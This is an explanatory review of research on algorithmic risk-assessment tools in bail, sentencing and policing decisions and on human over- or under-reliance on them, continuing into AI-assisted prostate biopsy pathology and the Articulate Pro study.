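COMPAS is a commercial tool from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Courts have used it for bail and sentencing, and Wisconsin's supreme court allowed limited use at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. Equivant has published little about how it works. Albright describes it as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is much simpler, a weighted sum of factors, like the PSA. Without the formula, outsiders can't be sure which description is right.

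The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), from the 1990s, is one of the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation worldwide. Its designers used theory and earlier research from clinical psychology and criminology to decide how to combine its factors.

Most tools now in use are simple formulas of these kinds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which has used a random forest (a model that combines the results of many decision trees). Complex models are harder to explain, and they do best with images, sound and text, while a criminal record contains only a short list of facts such as age and convictions.

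Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists well over a hundred counties and cities elsewhere. Oklahoma County joined the list in 2025, and Guilford County in North Carolina and El Dorado County in California have start dates in 2026. By December 2025 the PSA had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts.

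The PSA, the LSI-R and Pennsylvania's random forest do not use language models. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a large language model in the judge's place and found that it sorted defendants less accurately than the judge in their Dane County trial. They published in September 2025, so the result may not hold for newer models.

### How accurate the tools are

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed research on six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if such a tool compared a released person who was arrested again with one who was not, it would rank the first as riskier about 64 to 73% of the time. The AUC is not the percentage of people the tool is right about.

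Another review found that sentencing tools had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who report that range, add that very few validation studies report calibration, so it is often unclear what probability of reoffending a score represents.

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) analysed 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. It excluded most of the state's cases, largely because of poor jail records. Among people with the lowest score for missed hearings, 90% came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The share who avoided a new arrest or charge fell from 92% at the lowest score for new arrests to 59.6% at the highest. The AUC was 0.713 for the missed-hearing score and 0.678 for the new-arrest score.

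The violence flag did worse, with an AUC of 0.584. Flagged people were more likely to face a new violent arrest or charge (about 13%, compared with about 5% of the others), but about seven in eight of them faced none.

The man in the example has the highest score for a new arrest, yet on New Mexico's figures he would have a 60% chance of avoiding one. Boone County's sheet gives people with the same score a 70% chance. A score therefore ranks people by risk, but the probability it corresponds to varies from place to place. The ranking can also fail locally. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports that in this South Dakota county, the scores for missed hearings did not separate people at higher and lower risk, and that both scales predicted less well for Native American people than for white people.

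Whether this is good enough depends on the alternative. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that once supported such tools, called their predictions "very weak guesses" and asked for their abolition. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) reply in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that the tools should be compared with a judge skimming documents for a few minutes, and that decades of research favour statistical prediction over unaided judgment. Both sides could be right, since weak predictions can still be more accurate than a judge's. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm decide bail could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. But Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine learning model built for research and assumed that no judge could overrule it.

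### The COMPAS fairness dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true.

Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 100, and police later arrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

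| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Share of new arrests that the tool flagged | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and Northpointe defended its tool by pointing to this kind of equality. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group, which is the kind of gap ProPublica found.

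Changing the cut-offs can remove one kind of unfairness but creates another. Suppose the tool flagged only 10% of the people in group A who were not arrested again, as in group B, and still flagged 60% of those who were. It would then flag 30 people correctly and 5 wrongly, so 86% of its flags in group A would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. The same flag would now understate the risk in group A relative to group B.

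The conflict follows from the definitions. If *p* is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

When a tool has the same predictive value and sensitivity for two groups with different base rates of reoffending, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. The exceptions are a tool whose flags are always right and one that never flags anyone who later reoffends. A better formula can shrink the gap but not close it while the tool still makes mistakes.

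Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cite several studies that found flaws in ProPublica's analysis, and note that studies of other tools do not consistently show the same pattern. Some of these found better prediction for people of colour. Those findings are relevant to how large the problem is in a given court, but the arithmetic applies wherever base rates differ.

The base rates may be unfair because they count arrests, and if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Leaving race out of the formula does not solve this. Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants, for example, and the PSA gives two points for being under 23. Judges working without a tool read the same records, as Desmarais, Monahan and Austin point out, and nobody can inspect how they weigh them.

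### The Kentucky study

When a tool's predictions and recommendations are introduced together, researchers can't easily tell which of them changed judges' decisions. Kentucky had the predictions before it had the recommendations, so Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendations.

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, the state's tool before the PSA, consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, more than any other answer. Judges heard only the level: low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The law of June 2011 recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for low and moderate levels. Those two levels made up 90% of cases, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

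Albright analysed more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the formula did not change. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

The first of two designs, *differences-in-differences*, compares how two groups changed over time. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so their trend is used to estimate what would have happened to low- and moderate-risk defendants without one. Relative to that estimate, lenient bail for these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

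The second design, *differences-in-discontinuities*, compares only defendants near the line, who had almost the same score but different recommendations. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, because defendants above the line were labeled "high" and more often had a felony conviction. Before the law, when neither side had a recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, and subtracting it leaves 6.2. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

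One complication remained. The law also required court officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a prediction they had not heard before. Albright estimated how often this happened from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Having the lower label raised lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must already have been using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). That gives, in percentage points,

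effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the "high" label

Based on the gap before the law, the label's effect was between 0 and 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30 to 40% increase in lenient bail for defendants near the cutoff.

This range depends on the assumptions that the underlying estimates are exact and that judges used the labels equally often at both lines. However, less than three months of data come from before the law, and the estimates for that period are noisy. A separate check avoids both assumptions. For people with no risk points and only a misdemeanour charge, the label "low" gave judges no new information, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

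### Why a recommendation might change a decision

If recommendations mattered only as a source of information, the new law should have changed little, since most judges already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces when a released person misses court or commits a crime. In the model, a judge requires money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for releasing > chance of detention × cost of detaining

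Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it. The expected burden on the judge from releasing the defendant is 2 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of leaving the defendant in jail, which would burden the judge by 3 units, so its expected burden is 1.5 units and the judge requires it. If the legislature has recommended release and the blame for misconduct falls to 5 units, the expected burden of release drops to 1 unit and the judge releases the defendant, even though the predicted risk is still 20%.

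The evidence for this explanation is indirect because Albright did not measure blame. The study cites press reports that judges in New York routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. It also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Other explanations also fit the Kentucky data. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, in which case a recommendation that came only from a software company might have had less effect. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override, even a two-word one.

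Fear of blame could also push judges towards detention. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A New Jersey judge who releases the 22-year-old against the framework's advice risks similar blame.

### Whether this is over-reliance

The judges in Kentucky over-relied on the recommendation only if it was wrong in the cases where it changed their decisions. Albright's study measures bail decisions but not what the defendants did next. Most people released before trial return to court without a new arrest, so many of the extra releases may have corrected the judges' earlier harshness. In other cases, the judge and the legislature may have agreed about the risk but disagreed about how much to accept, and no later event can show which was right.

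Judges could still over-rely on recommendations because following them offers protection from blame if a defendant reoffends. For example, a judge who has heard from a victim about threats that no score includes may see that a recommendation to release is wrong and follow it anyway.

The evidence that people follow wrong advice is clearer for an older kind of aid, the sentencing guideline. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed, although redoing the arithmetic would have exposed the error.

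Even after June 2011, Kentucky's judges went against the recommendation and required money bail in about half of low- and moderate-risk cases.

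## When judges and police depart from the score

An override is a mistake only if following the recommendation would have turned out better. Counting Kentucky's overrides therefore cannot show whether its judges relied on the tool too little. Researchers also need to know what each defendant would have done under the decision the judge rejected, and there is no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

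### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and police arrest 12 of them again. A risk tool would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of the 12 people arrested again, 8 were among those 70, and 4 were among the 10 whom only the judge would release. The judge jailed the other 10 people the tool would have released. The tool's choices would have led to 8 new arrests if none of those 10 had been arrested again, and 18 if all of them had. The judge's total of 12 lies within that range, so the record cannot show which choices were better.

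This is the selective labels problem. Researchers can't solve it by assuming that the jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because that assumes an answer to the question under study, which is whether judges know anything useful that isn't reflected in the score. The judge may have jailed people because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a victim, and then they really were more dangerous than their scores suggest. Or the judge may have reacted to something irrelevant.

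Researchers can get around this problem by randomising which cases come with a score, or by using courts that already assign cases to judges more or less at random.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues took the first route. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they ran the first randomised trial of a risk tool with a real judge. The judge saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of cases and decided the others without them. In each of the 1,891 first arrests analysed, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond.

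An invented example shows how randomising solves the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 cases.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

The second row shows the number of false negatives, which fell by 10. A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and nobody can count those directly. Because the cases were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of such people, N. The false positives are then N − 560 without the PSA and N − 550 with it, so they rose by 10 whatever N is. The trial can therefore show whether the PSA changes the number of mistakes the judge makes, though not what that number is.

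In the real data, the judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually with a more lenient decision. Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge's decisions would therefore have matched the recommendations in roughly two-thirds of cases even if the judge had not seen them, so most of the agreement did not come from reliance on the tool.

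The judge's errors did not change significantly, either in total or by type. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it did not, and found no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override. If the PSA changed some decisions and the number of errors stayed about the same, it must have caused about as many mistakes as it prevented.

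Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. No cases in the trial were decided this way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but the range was narrow enough to show that the PSA would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Its false negatives were not clearly more or less common than the judge's. The judge is the better choice for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the data do not show which is better, and they did not favor the PSA at any ratio tested. This result depends partly on local policy, because Dane County could have reserved cash bail for higher scores.

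These interim results cover about 40% of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis. The researchers also judge each decision only by what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so they count cash bail as correct even for someone who would have been arrested again with or without it.

### Whether the trial understates the tool's influence

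Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial's design may have affected how the judge responded to the score. Only one judge took part, and that judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score half the time may get used to deciding without it. The same judge might rely on it far more if the county showed it in every case.

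Raji and Liu model two further effects. A judge may stop responding to high-risk flags once there are too many to act on, and may lose trust in the tool after seeing it make mistakes. In all three models, the effect of showing one score depends on the scores the judge has seen before, whereas the standard analysis assumes that each case is separate. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests to make that assumption more credible. This excludes defendants the judge has met before, but it does not remove the effect of the judge's own habits. Raji and Liu present no observations of judges behaving as modeled, so the size of the problem is unknown. A trial could measure it by varying, from judge to judge, the share of cases in which the score is shown.

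Laboratory experiments on predicting recidivism avoid this difficulty by assigning people, rather than cases, to work with or without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two from 2019. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. In the other, by Green and Chen, people with the advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone, so following it more would have improved their predictions. These results suggest under-reliance, but the participants' answers did not send anyone to jail, and they were not blamed for mistakes.

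### What happens when judges override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's own tool scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing a hearing and of being arrested again, and it recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The overall override rate was 18% because the tool recommended release for most people.

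Judges in this city work in shifts, and which judge gets a case is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the algorithm would have done by itself:

1. They took everyone with a score at or below some cutoff.
2. They looked for judges who released nearly all of those people. The share who then missed a hearing or were arrested again approximates what would have happened if the court had released the whole group, as the algorithm would have done with that cutoff.
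3. Where no judge released quite everybody, they fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
4. They repeated this for other cutoffs and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

The last step keeps disagreements about policy out of the comparison. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers to detain more of them gets the same result as the algorithm set to detain the same number. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

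About 90% of the judges did worse by overriding the score than they would have by following it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though the margin of error is wide. They also estimate that if the court had released everybody, 14.7% would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. Among the defendants the judges did release, the figure was 15.9%, even though the judges had jailed about one defendant in six.

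The remaining 10% or so beat the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half fairly well. The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others, and at similar scores. They also did not differ in years of experience, political party or whether they had a law degree. The only characteristic that set them apart was that they were less likely to be former police officers.

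The two groups also used the recorded facts behind the score in much the same way. What differed was their use of everything else in the report:

- The weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which says much about risk. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people charged with violence against an adult, which does.
- They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often at the same risk score. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.
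- After a case in which some other defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly moved.

Angelova and colleagues tested this reading further by training one model to predict the better judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone, and another to predict the weaker judges' decisions. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever they added to those facts was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that they added mostly noise.

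For most judges in this city, then, overriding the score amounts to relying on it too little. This conclusion assumes that the decision's only purpose is to avoid missed hearings and new arrests, as it is under the law there. The result barely changed when Angelova and colleagues gave more weight to serious crimes. The conclusion also depends on the fitted lines, but several other ways of drawing them gave similar results.

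The finding seems to conflict with the result from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. But the tools differ, and a single judge in Wisconsin could easily belong to the skilled 10%. The studies also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations using the county's own line between bond and bail, so the tool would do worse if that line was too harsh. Angelova and colleagues moved the line to match each judge and tested only the ranking. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still produce worse recommendations if officials set the line badly.

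### Judges who follow often and judges who rarely do

A comparison by RAND, a US research institute, also suggests that overriding the tool does little to improve safety. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where the tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed that advice less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The second group released over three times as many defendants as the first, yet recidivism was no different among the defendants assigned to each group. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation between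 judges by anything they observed about the judges.

Sentencing is harder to assess, because a judge may legitimately care about more than risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and below the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered.

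Overall incarceration did not change, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. This shift should have reduced crime if the score gave judges new information, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Age was partly the reason. Young people reoffend more, so they scored high, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

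A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may accept the prediction but think a harsher one unjust. Calling this under-reliance would treat a disagreement about punishment as an error about risk. Other departures in Virginia are harder to defend, since judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

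### A tool that judges ignored

Judges in Pennsylvania simply did not look at their tool. Since July 2020 the state's courts have had a sentencing tool that scores the risk of a new conviction from 0 to 18. After years of public protest about racial bias, the sentencing commission hid the score from judges, who see only a small text box. It reads "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The first message is a suggestion to order a background report on the defendant before sentencing.

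For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form it appeared. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. According to the commission's own figures, judges ordered reports no more often after the tool was introduced than before.

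Pruss found that most judges had no use for the tool's advice. They already had settled habits about when to order a report, and in many counties the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by asking the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, which a low-risk defendant might spend in jail. Some judges distrusted the statistics or disliked reducing a person to a number, but this was seldom the main reason they ignored the tool. Even enthusiasts for risk assessment ignored it, and one said the county's own tool was "shinier and faster".

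Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. Pruss argues that those who did were probably more interested in such tools than their colleagues, so actual use may be even lower. It is unclear whether ignoring the tool did any harm. Its box requests more information and doesn't recommend a sentence, so no wrong sentence can be traced to rejecting it.

### Spain's 95%

The usual counterexample is VioGén, a system that Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007 for cases of violence by a partner or former partner. When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in a questionnaire and the software turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give her. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's risk level in about 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the ministry's case files, so the figure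 is not broken down by officer, risk level or outcome.

Officers could raise the software's level but not lower it, and this rule alone makes a high rate of agreement likely. Suppose that officers working without the software would have chosen the same level in 850 of 1,000 cases, a higher one in 70 and a lower one in 80. If they raised the level in all 70, they would still keep the software's level in 93% of cases. A rate of 95% would mean that they had raised it in 50 and left it unchanged in the other 20. If instead they would have chosen a higher level in 300 cases but raised it in only 50, the rate would still be 95%, although they had kept a lower level than they would have chosen on their own in 250 cases.

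The mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations, but only about 10% of all their cases were overrides in the harsher direction, the only kind Spanish officers could make. Counting only those overrides, the judges kept the recommendation about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the Spanish officers. That gap is much smaller than the usual contrast between defiant judges and obedient police suggests.

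An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can express that view in the questionnaire answers that the software scores, and will then have no reason to change the result. Some of the 95% may therefore be cases in which the score already reflected the officer's own judgment.

Better data could separate these possibilities. The most useful addition would be a box where officers recorded their own risk rating before seeing the software's. Researchers could then count how often officers gave up a higher rating for the software's lower one, and how often violence followed. Or the ministry could compare officers who received similar cases by chance, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. Outcomes alone would not be enough, because police protection changes them. If police guard a woman whom the software rated at high risk and nothing happens, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may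 have worked. An attack after a low rating is better evidence that the rating was wrong, but it counts as over-reliance only if the officer would have rated the case higher without the software or could have checked something that showed the danger.

In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", so every case now starts at low risk or above. The 95% figure describes the old system. A new figure would not be directly comparable, because the software now makes some of the increases that officers once had to make.

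Prisons in Catalonia have used another tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. Its full version combines 43 factors into a level of risk, which staff consider when deciding on matters such as leave and parole. Staff may replace the calculated level if they give reasons, and reported figures suggest that they do so in only about 3% of cases. They have more time than a police officer taking a complaint, and they know the prisoner, so haste is unlikely to explain their agreement. But many of the 43 factors require their professional judgment, so the score partly reflects their own opinion, and their 97% agreement rate is no better proof of over-reliance than the 95% rate among police.

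### Why judges and police might differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools or use them as a mental shortcut. They point to the high rate of overrides, the null result in Dane County and the declining influence of Virginia's score over time, which should have risen if judges were growing complacent. They acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically. The review also draws mostly on American courts, so it provides little evidence about police officers or prison staff in Spain.

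The conclusion holds on average but is weaker for individual decisions, because judges who override the score too often in some cases can still defer to it too easily in others. In Dane County, each decision that the PSA changed for the worse was a small instance of over-reliance, even though the total number of errors stayed about the same.

If Spanish officials do defer more, the most obvious possible explanation is the difference in role. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed volunteered that judges do not like being told what to do, and one began by saying that voters had "elected [them] to be a judge, not a robot". Independence is part of a judge's job, whereas police officers work within a chain of command and fill in the VioGén form as part of a ministry procedure.

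Judges can depart from the score often even when they have little time. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), pretrial hearings in the United States last two to five minutes, and the mid-Atlantic judges generally decided before the hearing, from a short report with the scores on it. Psychologists would predict automation bias under these conditions, yet the judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

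The interface matters both when people ignore the score and when they accept it. Pennsylvania's judges could ignore a box they had not asked for and did not have to interact with. Spanish officers had to complete the questionnaire themselves, and the software's risk level stood unless they changed it. Raising it took an extra step and committed colleagues to more work.

Concern about blame can push officials' decisions in either direction. The protection from blame that Albright describes in Kentucky may also explain why, as Stevenson and Doleac suggest, sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell after the state adopted a tool that authorised only increases. Spanish officers have similar protection, because if a woman is attacked after they kept the software's low level, they can say they followed the procedure. But fear of such an attack also gives them a reason to raise the level, and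 an officer who does so can hardly be blamed for leaving her unprotected. It is impossible to tell which pressure is stronger from a record that shows only the level the officer finally kept.

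## How AI enters a pathologist's reading of a slide

Pathologists can check software's output against the tissue on the screen, unlike judges, who cannot check a risk score against what a defendant will do. How carefully pathologists check depends partly on what the software shows them and whether they see it before or after reaching a diagnosis.

### From biopsy to report

A doctor takes several cores of prostate tissue with a needle. Laboratory staff preserve the cores in formalin, set them in wax, cut them into thin slices and mount these on glass slides. They stain the slices with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that turn cell nuclei blue and most other material pink. A scanner then photographs each slide, and the pathologist reads the image on a monitor.

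The image is too large for a neural network to process at once. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) explain in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* that Paige Prostate works at half a thousandth of a millimetre per pixel. At that resolution, an area of 20 by 15 millimetres fills 1.2 billion pixels. Such software therefore cuts the image into small patches, analyses each one and combines the results.

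Besides a flag or a heat map, some programs suggest a grade. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five Grade Groups, with group 1 the least aggressive, by how far the glands have lost their normal structure. Other programs count cells. Aignostics (2026) sells research-only software that counts dividing cells and measures how much of a sample is tumour, which pathologists usually estimate by eye.

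If the diagnosis is still in doubt, the pathologist can order *immunohistochemistry*, a further stain that uses antibodies to show particular proteins. *Revolutionizing Pathology with Artificial Intelligence* explains that prostate biopsies often need it because benign tissue and cancer can look alike. The pathologist then signs a report, and specialists meet to decide which treatments to offer based on the report.

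### Learning from one label per slide

Paige's developers trained their network by matching slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York with the reports that pathologists had already written. Each report showed whether a slide contained cancer but not where. This saved pathologists from outlining every cancer by hand on thousands of slides, which would have taken a very long time. *Paige Prostate*, a summary of regulatory documents by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the number of training slides as 33,543.

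The method is called *multiple instance learning*. In the simplest version, the network scores each patch from 0 to 1, and the highest patch score becomes the slide's score. Suppose a slide with cancer has patches scoring 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The slide's score of 0.6 is too low, so training adjusts the network to give the third patch, and others like it, a higher score. If a benign slide has a patch scoring 0.7, training lowers that score, because no patch on a benign slide contains cancer. Over thousands of slides, the network learns to give high scores to patterns that appear on cancer slides and not on benign ones.

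Training of this kind reinforces any pattern that separates the two groups of slides, including accidental ones. If a hospital's staff had often drawn on cancer slides with a pen, the network could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Mistakes in the reports also carry over into the training data, because a cancer that the original pathologist missed is labeled as benign tissue.

Developers can also train a network on what later happened to the patients. The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates how a patient's cancer will progress, lists 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer in the training data. These labels don't depend on a pathologist's opinion of the slide, although treatment affects who survives.

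### Why a new scanner or hospital can cause errors

A different scanner or batch of dye changes an image's colours and sharpness, so the network receives different pixel values for the same tissue. The developer's threshold for a flag stays the same. If that threshold is 0.5 and a small cancer scores 0.55 on one scanner and 0.48 on another, the network flags only the first scan.

Even repeat scans on the same scanner can give different results. In tests for the FDA's review of Galen Second Read (now Ibex Prostate Detect), staff scanned 38 cancer-free slides three times on one scanner. The software classified 33, 35 and 33 of them correctly, so its result changed for at least two slides. The FDA cleared the software for use with only one scanner model.

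Laboratories can screen out some bad images. Galen measures how much tissue is on the slide and how much of it is blurred, and gives no cancer score if either figure is outside set limits. Leica Biosystems (2026) announced FDA clearance for separate software that looks for faults such as air bubbles and pen marks. Stain is harder to standardise. Business Wire's *Leeds NHS Innovation to Accelerate Global Adoption of AI-enabled Pathology* describes a tool that a Leeds hospital trust developed to check stain, because slight variations in it can limit how well AI works. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, an October 2026 review, still lists differences between scanners among the barriers to routine use.

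Patients also differ between hospitals. Before their study, Browning and colleagues found that the share of prostate biopsies with a malignant diagnosis ranged from 55% to 76% across three English centres. That difference alone would give the same software different predictive values.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (April 2026) counted only seven FDA-authorised programs that analyse whole-slide images. Four were systems from 2004 to 2009 for scoring immunohistochemistry. The others were Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read and ArteraAI Prostate. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that ArteraAI Breast was authorised on 4 May.

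| Tool | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate Detect | Suspicious or not, with one marked point | FDA authorisation in 2021; UK and EU marks |
| Paige Prostate Grade and Quantify | Suggested grade, tumour length and percentage | UK and EU marks |
| Ibex Prostate Detect | Flag, score and heat map for cases first read as benign | FDA clearance in January 2025 |
| ArteraAI Prostate | Likely course of a known cancer | FDA authorisation in July 2025 |
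| ArteraAI Breast | Risk group for some early breast cancers | FDA clearance in May 2026 |

Regulators authorise a product for a particular use, so the same product can be a diagnostic device in one setting and a research tool in another. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate for use after the pathologist's first review, with a named scanner and viewer. When Leica added Paige's prostate programs to its software store in 2026, it offered them for research only, according to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Leica Biosystems brings Tempus pathology products to Aperio AI Store*. Ibex Medical Analytics has EU certification and UK registration for programs that American laboratories may use only in research.

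### The Articulate Pro study

Most evidence on these tools comes from experiments with archived slides. In the Articulate Pro study, however, Browning and colleagues followed the use of Paige Prostate in ordinary work at National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. The study began in June 2022 and lasted about two years. Its 11 pathologists, all specialists in urological disease, reported 1,049 of the 1,613 cases with AI. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

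| Phase | How pathologists worked | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Second read, as a pilot | 59 |
| 3 | Second read | 386 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 604 |

In a *second read*, the pathologist diagnosed the case, ordering any extra stains or opinions, and locked the report before opening the AI's output. If the two disagreed about whether the patient had cancer, or about the highest grade in the case, the pathologist had to order immunohistochemistry or ask a colleague. A disagreement between grades 4 and 5 did not count, because it seldom affects treatment. In a *concurrent read*, the pathologist could see the AI's output from the start.

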